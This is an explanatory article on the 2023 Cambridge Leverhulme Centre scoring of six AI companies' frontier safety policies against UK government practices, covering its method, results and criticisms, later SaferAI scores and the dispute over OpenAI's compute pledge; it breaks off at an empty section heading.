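# The Leverhulme Centre researchers' 2023 scoring of AI company safety policies

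## What did the UK government ask AI companies to publish?

In late October 2023, 15 researchers scored the AI safety policies of six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) against 42 practices that the UK government had just published. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 82%, and Meta the lowest, 48%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at the University of Cambridge published the results ("the CFI report").

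The companies had written their policies for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first global summit on AI safety, with about 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its topic was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Officials wanted the talks to focus on misuse, such as someone using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mostly to other international bodies and to national policy.

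Talks with companies began on 4 September, according to the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement to Parliament. One of the summit's five objectives was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. In September, Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, also asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies. The companies had no legal duty to respond, and the government said it had "encouraged" them to publish.

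The answers came out on Friday 27 October, five days before the summit opened. On the same day, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), or the Emerging Processes paper, which the CFI researchers used as the standard for their scoring.

### Nine areas and 42 practices

The Emerging Processes paper has nine chapters, one for each area of safety, and each chapter opens with a list of practices. The areas differ a good deal in size.

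| Area | Practices | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Set in advance the level of risk that would trigger extra safeguards |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Let independent outsiders test a model, especially before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Give details of a specific model before training, during training and before release |
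| Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Screen and monitor staff to reduce the risk of theft by insiders |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Set up a clear public process for outsiders to report flaws in a model |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Work with outside researchers on social effects, such as those on employment |
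| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data for material that could give a model dangerous capabilities |

In the table, red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or break its rules. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

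Six of the areas, from model evaluations down to research on risks, match voluntary safety promises that many of the companies had made to the US government in July 2023, known as the White House commitments. Those six areas contain 25 of the 42 practices. The UK government proposed two more areas, misuse and training data, because it thought risk management would probably need more than the July promises. The remaining area, responsible capability scaling, comes first in the paper and was its newest idea.

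Its seven practices, slightly shortened, are these:

1. Assess a model's risks thoroughly before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
2. Specify "risk thresholds" in advance that limit how much risk the company will accept.
3. Commit in advance to specific extra safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment, allowing for uses that nobody intended.
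5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed safeguards are missing.
6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with government authorities and other AI companies.
7. Commit to strong internal accountability and governance, together with outside verification.

The practices are meant to work as a sequence. Suppose a company decides not to release a model that significantly raises the risk of cyberattacks. It first has to define which test results would cross that line, precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had done so. It may also set a lower line, so that safeguards are in place before the model reaches the dangerous one. If the model crosses a line in testing and the safeguards are not ready, the company stops work or restricts access to the model. The government wanted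 some of this to happen before training begins, because thieves can steal even an unreleased model. Its suggestions for accountability included sign-off by the company's board and named individuals for key decisions.

Each of the 42 entries contains several smaller recommendations, and a company might follow one and not the rest. Under outside evaluation, for instance, the government suggested giving testers enough time, the means to fine-tune the model (to train it further on data of their choosing) and access to versions without safety measures. The government wrote the misuse chapter for models that customers reach through the developer's servers. It acknowledged that many of the chapter's measures are unavailable to a developer that releases a model's weights to the public, as Meta did with its Llama models.

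### What status the practices had

The government called the paper "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and wrote that it was not government policy that had to be enacted. It said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of practices, and that companies were best placed to judge which ones applied to them. Some companies were already using some of the ideas, while academics and civil society groups were still discussing others. The government warned that a few might turn out to be technically infeasible or undesirable.

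The UK government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, stated more bluntly that safety best practices "have not yet been established for frontier AI development". The CFI report nonetheless treats the 42 practices as best practice that companies "should be following". The government had somewhat encouraged that reading by also offering the paper as a guide to "what good policy might look like" for people reading the companies' documents.

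### What the companies had in front of them

If the companies had not seen the 42 practices when they wrote their policies, a gap in a policy may only mean that nobody had asked the company about that practice.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes a separate page that links to the company policies. According to that page, the government had asked companies to outline their policies "across nine areas of AI safety". The page describes each area in about a sentence and doesn't list the individual practices. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) states that the company had also provided its responses in a letter dated 5 October, about three weeks before *Emerging processes* appeared. The acknowledgements in *Emerging processes* note that the government shared the document with the companies before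 publication, but they give no date. Some companies may therefore have had a draft while they finished their responses, but Anthropic, which scored highest, can have had an early draft at most.

The headings in the companies' documents also suggest that the government had sent them an earlier list. Meta (2023) and OpenAI (2023) both answered under "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where the paper has "preventing and monitoring model misuse", and both wrote of "priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks". They presumably copied these phrases from the earlier list, since two companies are unlikely to choose the same long phrases by chance. Google DeepMind (2023) mentioned a request about seven areas. The government described two of the nine areas as additional, so the list may have grown from seven during September, though this is a guess.

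In its *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a statement to Parliament on 9 November 2023, the UK government said the companies had published their policies in response to the Emerging Processes paper, but the dates do not fit that sequence. Most likely, the companies responded to a list of headings and received the detailed practices late in the drafting or after it.

### Two answers to the same heading

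Because the companies had only headings to work from, they produced very different kinds of document. The differences are clearest for responsible capability scaling, because the companies had the least existing material to reuse there.

In its answer, Meta describes a decade of work by its research laboratory, its continuing investment in a Responsible AI team and the care it took over recent releases, including the Llama models. It also mentions the White House commitments and welcomes the summit as a chance to explore what future systems may need. The answer contains no risk thresholds, safeguards tied to them or conditions for a pause. At least four of Meta's answers include nearly the same paragraph about the White House commitments. The government's paper lists six practices for monitoring misuse, but Meta's entire reply on that area, in an archived copy, is "See response above."

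OpenAI said it was still developing its policy, a framework that would track several categories of risk, including cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and would provide for "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes. A new team would run it. OpenAI did not say what the thresholds would be or what would happen at each. The one mechanism already in place was a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. The board did not decide whether models should be trained.

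Meta described its past practices but gave no plan, and OpenAI's plan lacked its central parts. Microsoft described its internal reviews and the board it shared with OpenAI, and referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy for the rest. Only Anthropic had a finished document. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that the company had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September. The RSP sorts models into safety levels with stricter requirements at each, and commits Anthropic to pause if its models' capabilities advance faster than its ability to meet those requirements. Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth level or those above it. Policies of this kind have since become common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among twelve companies that have published one.

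### A seventh policy, and pages that changed

The government's list now has seven companies, one more than the CFI researchers scored. The addition is Inflection, an American AI start-up. The government's press release of 27 October names only the other six, and the policy from Inflection (2023) is dated 30 October. Just before the summit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, published its own assessment. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* calls Inflection "a late addition to the list" and does not review its policy either.

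The scores are also harder to check because the policies were published on the companies' own sites, which the companies could edit at any time, rather than in one fixed government publication. The government's summit website, preserved in a copy of the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), lists links for each company, area by area. Anthropic spread its answers over several web pages, and Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) is a blog post that summarises a longer document.

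OpenAI's text later changed. MIRI quoted the original sentence at the time, "We refer to our policy as a Risk-Informed Development Policy", and the CFI report and Microsoft's document also use that name. In a later copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, "Preparedness Framework" replaces the old name. This may be the only change, and it would not affect a score, but a reader who opens one of these pages now cannot assume that the text is exactly what the CFI researchers read in October 2023.

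## How were the policies scored, and what were the results?

The 15 scorers worked on AI safety, governance, risk, foresight or forecasting. Nine signed the CFI report: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (first author), Yaqub Chaudhary, Jeffrey Ladish, Yolanda Lannquist, Alexandru Marcoci, Tim Schreier, Jaime Sevilla, Zach Stein-Perlman and Mónica Alejandra Ulloa Ruiz. The other six stayed anonymous. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the group only in general terms, as including researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, experts on AI regulation, and at least one person each from forecasting, language model security and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend). They did not state whether any scorer had ties to the six companies, and readers cannot check this for the anonymous scorers.

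### From marks to percentages

A policy earned 2 points for each of the 42 practices it met, 1 point for each it "maybe" met and nothing for each it failed to meet. A company's score is its percentage of the maximum 84 points. The researchers also set letter grades: A for 90% and above, B for 80–90%, C for 70–80%, D for 60–70%, E for 50–60% and F for anything lower.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored six policies on 42 practices, giving 252 marks. They wrote that at least two people independently assigned and checked each mark. If two people judged each mark and the group split the work evenly, each scorer made about 34 judgements. The scorers had only a few days to do this before the summit opened.

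The researchers took inspiration from structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for getting estimates from a group of experts when hard data are scarce. They cite a practical guide to one such method, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers it privately. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ, and privately answer again. The organisers combine the second answers, often by averaging them. The private first round makes it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the others, and the discussion lets people correct misreadings before they answer again.

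The CFI researchers kept this approach's varied expertise, independent scoring and opportunities for discussion. They did not describe a second round of scoring or explain how they settled disagreements between two scorers. They also gave no figure for how often scorers disagreed, which would be useful because the middle mark, "maybe", is hard to apply consistently. It could go to a policy that clearly follows half of a practice's recommendations or to one that touches vaguely on all of them. The researchers linked to their scoring spreadsheet, where readers could enter different marks and see how the totals changed.

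Every practice counts equally, so areas with more practices count for more. Security is worth up to 16 points, responsible capability scaling 14 and misuse 12. Model evaluations, research and training data are worth 8 each. Model reporting, vulnerability reporting and identifiers of AI-generated material are worth 6 each.

### The results

| Company | Score | Letter | Points out of 84 (approx.) | Points lost (approx.) |
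|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 69 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 63 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | 63 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 62 | 22 |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 48% | F | 40 | 44 |

The percentages come from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. The letter grades are based on their grade bands, and the points are the percentages multiplied by 84 and rounded.

One point equals about 1.2 percentage points. OpenAI therefore trails Google DeepMind and Microsoft by one point, which is the difference between "maybe" and "meets" on one practice. Anthropic is six points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The largest gap between neighbors in the ranking is 13 points, between OpenAI and Amazon.

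The researchers wrote that no company meets more than 82% of the practices. That is true, but the scores also count "maybe" marks, so a company may meet a smaller share of the practices than its score suggests. Anthropic's 69 points could come from 34 practices met, one "maybe" and seven failures, or from 27 practices met and 15 "maybes", in which case it would clearly meet only 64% of the list. The range is wider for Meta, whose 40 points could mean 20 practices met and 22 failed, or very few met and a "maybe" on nearly all the others.

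### Where each company gained and lost points

**Anthropic** did particularly well in responsible capability scaling because it was the only company with a published policy of that kind. It lost points mainly on data input controls and audits. The UK government meant this area to cover training data, but the scorers thought Anthropic had taken the question to be only about its users' data. As a result, its answer did not explain how the company collects training data, audits it or responds to what an audit finds.

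The heading alone allows that reading, since "data input" could easily mean what users type into a model. Anthropic had also answered before the detailed practices came out, so the lost points are weak evidence about how it handles training data. One of the four practices in this area was not met by any company, but full marks on the other three could have added as many as six points and raised Anthropic's score to about 89%, just short of an A. The researchers also wanted Anthropic to share more with outside auditors and governments, and they noted that answers spread over several web pages were harder to analyse.

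**Google DeepMind** scored fairly well in most areas. The scorers singled out its training data policy as notable and novel. The company explained that teams must send a request to a dedicated data team before using data for research, including training a frontier model. Ethics, security, legal and other staff then help review the data's origin, content and licence. The company may filter the data before anyone uses it, and the data team controls access afterwards.

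Google DeepMind lost most of its points in responsible capability scaling, because it was "currently preparing" its risk management for future models. It sketched one approach in some detail. Before training, each model would be assigned a risk category based on the projected performance of similar models. During training, staff would check that the model was not far exceeding the prediction. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. But Google DeepMind said it was only exploring this approach, and it neither committed to adopting it nor defined any thresholds.

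**Microsoft** got the same total, and the scorers called its security controls excellent. The one improvement they suggested was multi-party authorisation for model weights, so that no employee could access them alone. Microsoft also lost points mainly on capability scaling, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

That description is a little harsh, because Microsoft also cited the release reviews that its joint board with OpenAI has carried out since 2021, and its own separate safety review of how a model will work inside a product. Neither review decides whether to train a model, so they cover only part of what the government had in mind. Microsoft asked readers to treat its response and OpenAI's as a pair for OpenAI's frontier models. The scorers marked the two separately and gave Microsoft one point more than OpenAI, even though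 Microsoft was relying on OpenAI's policy.

**OpenAI** received praise for its safety research. Its policy promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it aimed to solve within four years. OpenAI lost points mainly because it had not yet published its scaling policy, which left three of the seven practices in that area unsettled: thresholds, safeguards at each threshold and preparations to pause.

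The researchers also rated OpenAI's security controls slightly below those of other companies. OpenAI's short answer on security covered outside audits, attempts by hired testers to break into its systems, and rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI also said it shares the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. It mentioned the threat from insiders in just one sentence, in its section on research, although the government had listed a separate practice for that threat.

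**Amazon** gave a shorter and less detailed response than the others. Its best section was on the physical security of its data centres. The scorers took points off under model reporting and information sharing because they found no mention of risk management or of model cards, which are short public documents describing a model's uses, limits and test results. Amazon also lost points there because it did not consider sharing more information with governments or commit to third-party audits.

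The criticism may be too sweeping. The AGORA archive's machine-generated summary of Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists risk assessments and "responsible AI documentation", so Amazon seems to have written something on both subjects. In any case, model reporting accounts for at most six of the about 35 points Amazon lost. The researchers did not explain why it lost the other 29 or more, beyond their general remark about the response's length and detail.

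**Meta** scored well on research into AI risks. It described a programme that tests draft AI policies with companies and policymakers, and a community of academics who study large language models. It lost points mainly in security and misuse. It promised to protect the weights of unreleased models only, by limiting access to staff who needed it and watching for insider threats. On misuse, it referred back to its answer on vulnerabilities, which listed ways for the public to report problems, including breaches of the rules for using Llama.

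Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues linked both weak sections to the dispute over whether companies should release the weights of frontier models. They quoted the government's paper, which says that releasing weights limits how well developers can prevent misuse, but that they can still take some steps, such as trying to enforce their licences. Meta was also scored out of 84, so it could lose points for practices that an open release rules out. That can explain only part of its result, because security and misuse together are worth 28 points and Meta lost about 44. Some of the remaining losses probably came from capability scaling, where Meta had offered no plan.

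### Patterns across the six companies

The researchers gave two examples of practices that no company followed. One was letting outsiders examine training data and sharing the results of the company's own data audits. The UK government recognised that training data is sensitive intellectual property, and suggested giving auditors either protected access or an artificial dataset with the sensitive information removed.

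The other was to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. The government's suggestions included practising withdrawals, warning customers that one might happen, and deciding in advance who has to approve one. Google DeepMind came fairly close to part of this when it mentioned tracking where a model is in use so that the company could roll it back, but only as a measure it might recommend for riskier models in future.

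No company did particularly well at sharing information with governments. The UK government wanted developers to report to the authorities before training a frontier model, describing the computing power and data they planned to use and explaining why the training would not create unacceptable risk. But it acknowledged that countries were still working out which institutions should receive such reports, and that this limited what companies could share. According to the UK government, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced plans for an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test models, on 26 October. The companies published their policies the next day. Some of the low marks may therefore reflect the lack of an obvious recipient as well as the companies' reluctance.

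At the other extreme, every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues said this might mean the wording was too broad or vague, and recommended that the government tighten it in future editions. The full entry supports their concern, since it covers ten kinds of research, from understanding the inner workings of models to reducing false answers and preventing crime, and sets no minimum amount. Any large AI developer would do some of this research for commercial reasons alone.

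### What the authors recommended

Above all, the authors wanted the other five companies to publish responsible capability scaling policies, which they considered necessary for transparency and assurance. Most of the points that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost were in this area, so finished policies could have raised their scores considerably. The authors thought that all six companies had more to do and that Meta and Amazon were significantly behind.

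Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped public comparison would encourage a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best safety policy. They did not think this would be enough, and also called for regulation to ensure companies follow best practice. They did not propose a particular law or discuss which of the 42 practices regulation should require.

They described their work as a rapid review, and invited more detailed analyses and criticism of both their approach and their results.

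## Was the ranking a sound reading of the documents?

The ranking is reliable at the top and bottom. Anthropic's policy covered more of the government's list than any other and Meta's covered the least, and two outside readers who didn't use the scoring sheet reached similar conclusions about both. The order of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI is much less reliable, as are several of the letter grades.

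### Were the 42 practices "best practice"?

The label matters because skipping an item is a failing only if the list is best practice rather than a menu of options. The UK government gave some support to both readings. Its press release said that best practices had not yet been established, and Emerging Processes is tentative in places, saying that its order doesn't reflect importance and that accepted tests don't yet exist for many relevant properties of models. One of the 42 practices is to "explore" databases of AI output, which the government warned could raise privacy and security problems. A company that considered such a database and decided against it may have been right, but it could lose as many points as a company that refused to set any risk thresholds.

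On the other side, the UK government wrote the paper partly so that readers could "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, and six long documents are hard to compare without a checklist. The government also told Parliament on 9 November that it had published the paper "to share best practice". In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues also called the scaling chapter a list of best practices, and said it was the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source.

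The comparison was therefore a fair use of the paper, but "best practice" was too strong a term for what the scorers measured. The term fits worst in responsible capability scaling, the area that contributed most to Anthropic's lead over the companies just below it. In 2023 the government had asked companies, roughly, to define acceptable risk, link it to what models can do and choose safeguards to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still listed a lack of clear methods for doing this.

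### How much depends on the weights?

Responsible capability scaling is worth 14 of the 84 points (17%) only because the government happened to list seven practices under it. Anthropic led the next three companies by six or seven points, so this area could account for its whole lead.

Suppose Anthropic earned all 14 scaling points and OpenAI earned 8, losing both points on each of the three practices it had left unsettled. That six-point difference is worth about 7 percentage points in the final score. It would be worth about 5 if the nine areas counted equally, and about 11 if scaling made up a quarter of the total, on the view that thresholds and pauses matter most. None of these weightings is obviously right, and the government declined to rank the practices.

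The letter grades are more sensitive to small scoring changes than the order is. Losing two of its 69 points would drop Anthropic to a C, since 67 out of 84 is 79.8%. Gaining two points would lift Amazon from E to D and Meta from F to E. So changing two marks by one step each could change the letter for three of the six companies.

Scoring errors also matter more for small gaps than for large ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did not report how often scorers disagreed, but suppose, as a rough assumption, that a quarter of each company's marks were one point too high or too low, at random. Two equally good policies would then be at least six points apart about one time in five, so Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind and Microsoft could be partly luck. A gap of 13 points, like the one between OpenAI and Amazon, would appear less than one time in a hundred. The one-point gap between OpenAI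 and Google DeepMind would not indicate which company's policy was better.

### Silence scored as failure

A policy that didn't mention a practice got the same zero as one that rejected it, though a company that says nothing about audits, for example, may still conduct them. This lowered Anthropic's score most on training data, because it had answered only about its users' data.

Meta, which came last overall, answered the intended question more directly. It said it had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from publicly available sources, left out some sites that hold a lot of personal information, and put every dataset through a privacy review. Even this answer did not address training data that could give a model dangerous capabilities, which was much of the government's concern.

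The scorers had good reason to give a zero when a policy didn't mention a practice. The government had asked for these documents to make the companies more transparent, and outsiders can only credit what they can read. If the scorers had filled the gaps from their own knowledge, they would probably have favored the companies they knew best. But "Fails to meet best practice" sounds like a finding about the company, when the scorers had only established that the policy didn't mention something. A separate mark for "not stated", even if it was also worth zero points, would have distinguished an omission in the document from a failing by the company.

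### Two readers without a scoring sheet

On 31 October 2023, MIRI published rankings by Nate Soares, who skimmed the policies, and Matthew Gray, who read them more closely.

| Company | CFI report | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Joint 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

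OpenAI's position differs the most between assessments. Soares put it close behind Anthropic, and Gray thought the comparison would depend on how OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy turned out. Gray considered OpenAI's plan to solve the control of superhuman AI within four years "wildly unrealistic", but gave the company credit for naming the problem and making a prediction that could prove wrong. The CFI scoring had little room for such credit. All six companies got the same two points for "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but OpenAI could lose points on several practices because of its missing thresholds.

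Gray also ranked Google DeepMind above Microsoft, although the two had tied in the CFI report, and judged DeepMind's answers equal or better in all nine areas. DeepMind mentioned that a model could help someone build a bioweapon, while Microsoft did not mention biological risks or catastrophes. Gray was less impressed by DeepMind's answer on monitoring AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind described using its records to count the benefits to researchers, but did not say whether it checked for users designing harmful proteins.

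The agreement among the three rankings is useful evidence, though they weren't fully independent. An early draft by Soares had Microsoft above DeepMind, and he reversed the order after hearing Gray's argument. Soares and Gray also both knew the CFI results by the time they published.

Soares would have given all six companies an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". He thought that any technical work bringing smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk, so no policy for continuing that work could have satisfied him. MIRI also pointed out that the CFI reviewers had asked only whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, not whether they were good. Anthropic's 82% therefore shows that its policy covered most of those requests, but does not measure how safe the policy would make anyone.

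Gray also said the companies' answers could be hard to compare in practice. If one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of flaws, another up to $20,000 and a third gives no figure, it isn't clear that the $5,000 difference matters or that the third company offers less. A reader may have little to judge unless a company resists the questions or gives a plainly bad answer.

### Was Anthropic's policy concrete enough to earn its lead?

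Anthropic's lead came mainly from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and close readers of that policy disagreed about how much it committed the company to do. Critics argued that the pause Anthropic had promised might never happen. Anthropic expected to be able to meet the listed security measures, and for the fourth safety level it had promised only to write a definition before it trained models at the third.

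Defenders said the policy was meant to work as a conditional pause, in which a company stops until it meets a standard and then carries on. A company that prepares early never has to stop, which gives it a reason to prepare. They also thought it sensible to leave the later levels until people knew more about the models involved. An essay from the time, *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name. It also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complaining that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with an ideal version some of its supporters had in mind.

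Five months later, Anderson-Samways and colleagues tested the policy against the more detailed recommendations in the government's scaling chapter, which the CFI researchers had not scored separately. They counted 27 and concentrated on those they thought essential for reducing catastrophic risk. They praised the commitment to pause and the requirement to test models in training every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power. But they found the thresholds too vague to verify. A model would reach the third level if it brought a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about what counts as significant. The government had wanted to avoid such disagreement.

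Their criticism of the tentative fourth level was more serious. Anthropic had suggested that a model might reach it once AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people without AI is above 1% a year. AI could then add about another 1% before the fourth level applied. The loosest limit they found in other industries for accidents on that scale was 0.01% a year, a hundred times lower. Anthropic's threshold would also change with the background risk, so if the risk from other sources rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% too.

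They still called the policy a "commendable first step", which is probably enough to justify its ranking, since none of the other five companies had a finished policy of this kind. Full marks for Anthropic's thresholds and the safeguards tied to them would be harder to defend. If the scorers gave two points for each, reducing both marks to "maybe" would lower Anthropic's score to 67 points and a C, still four points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

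The pause later turned out to depend on competitors as well. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 version by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

### Was Meta marked down for releasing model weights?

Meta argued in its policy that openness makes AI safer. It said people can find and fix risks more quickly when thousands of outside contributors examine a system. It pointed to more than a thousand models and software frameworks it had released over the past decade, but accepted that open release doesn't suit every model.

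The UK government agreed with part of this. It said that open access to low-risk models can help outsiders test them, and that for some models the benefits to research may outweigh the dangers. But it objected that developers can't recall weights after releasing them, and that users may be able to remove the safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommended releasing models in small or reversible ways first. Meta could reasonably complain that the misuse chapter was written for models running on the developer's own servers, so its business model lowered its score regardless of what it answered.

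That complaint can explain only a few points. An open release clearly rules out two of the six misuse practices, restricting individual users' access and withdrawing a model. It also weakens a third, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, because users can switch the filters off. If Meta scored nothing on these three and the researchers had left them out of its total, its score would have risen from 48% to about 51%. That is enough for an E, but Meta would still have been last, well behind Amazon's 58%. Even this adjustment favors Meta, since Meta also ran chatbots in its own apps, where it could filter messages and restrict users.

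Meta's answers themselves hurt its ranking more. Its one-line reply on misuse left out relevant material from elsewhere in the document. For example, Meta had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings were "marginal" and that it had dealt with them. It had also trained the model to give fewer harmful responses and published a list of forbidden uses. On security, apart from its promises about unreleased weights, Meta said little more than that its computing environments were appropriately secured. It could have explained how it checks its suppliers or responds to a break-in, even though it releases some models openly.

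Gray described Meta as "fighting the brief at several points" and also placed it last. Soares's agreement is weaker evidence here, because he thinks releasing the weights of capable enough models would lead to human extinction.

### What a stricter yardstick changes

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the newer policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They took their 65 criteria from a framework that adapts methods used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one by importance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

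The researchers scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 0% if it didn't mention the subject and 10% for a bare mention. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed every score, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

The scores were far lower than in 2023. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Here are the results for the six companies that appear in both exercises:

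| Company | CFI report, 2023 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The drop doesn't mean that the policies got worse, because most of these companies had no finished scaling policy in 2023 and the new criteria were deliberately more demanding than current industry practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best answers to each criterion from all twelve policies would score only 54% (51% in their detailed results). The weakness that Anderson-Samways and colleagues had found in Anthropic's thresholds was common. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

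The order changed too. OpenAI, fourth in 2023, was now one percentage point behind Anthropic, roughly where Soares and Gray had placed it. Meta was one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attributed this to Meta's more explicit commitments to model how harm could occur and to monitor models after release. They also cited DeepMind's more frequent use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They noted that broader assessments, which also count factors such as safety research, still put DeepMind ahead of Meta.

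## Do published policies show how safely a company behaves?

The 2023 scores and the stricter 2025 scores were both based on what companies had written. In MIRI's assessment, Soares objected that what matters is companies' "actual behavior on the ground". He wanted panels of independent actuaries, specialists in estimating risk, to judge how dangerous each developer is, so that nobody had to take a company's word that it was being careful enough. Ideally, he thought, companies would also pay the people they put at risk a premium based on those estimates. Gray thought a meaningful evaluation would have to consider a company's track record and its other statements.

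Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had a similar worry about testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, he said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and added, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework."

There is still a case for publishing and scoring safety policies. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the CFI report's named authors, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* that companies should announce good safety measures and show that they are taking them, partly because announcing them makes companies more likely to follow through. Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against a published promise. Comparing several policies makes omissions easier to spot, and a low ranking gives a company a reason to improve. Three disputes since 2023 provide evidence on both views.

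### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The most specific promise in OpenAI's scored policy was to spend 20% of its mid-2023 computing power on controlling AI much smarter than people. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the team responsible never received anything close to that. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

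Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. The original announcement spread the 20% over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Stein-Perlman had warned in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that the commitment was smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power might be very little by 2027. A commenter on his post reported hearing OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much computing power. The team could have been well supplied compared with other teams and still have had far less than a fifth of the total.

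According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That would fit the loosest reading of the promise, under which nearly everything could arrive in the last year, but OpenAI dissolved the team long before that year.

The pledge can't have made much difference to OpenAI's CFI score, since every company got full marks for doing safety research. The published figure made the shortfall easy to describe once it came to light, but no one could have discovered it by reading the policy. Insiders revealed it, speaking anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing it.

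### Did companies promise the UK early access?

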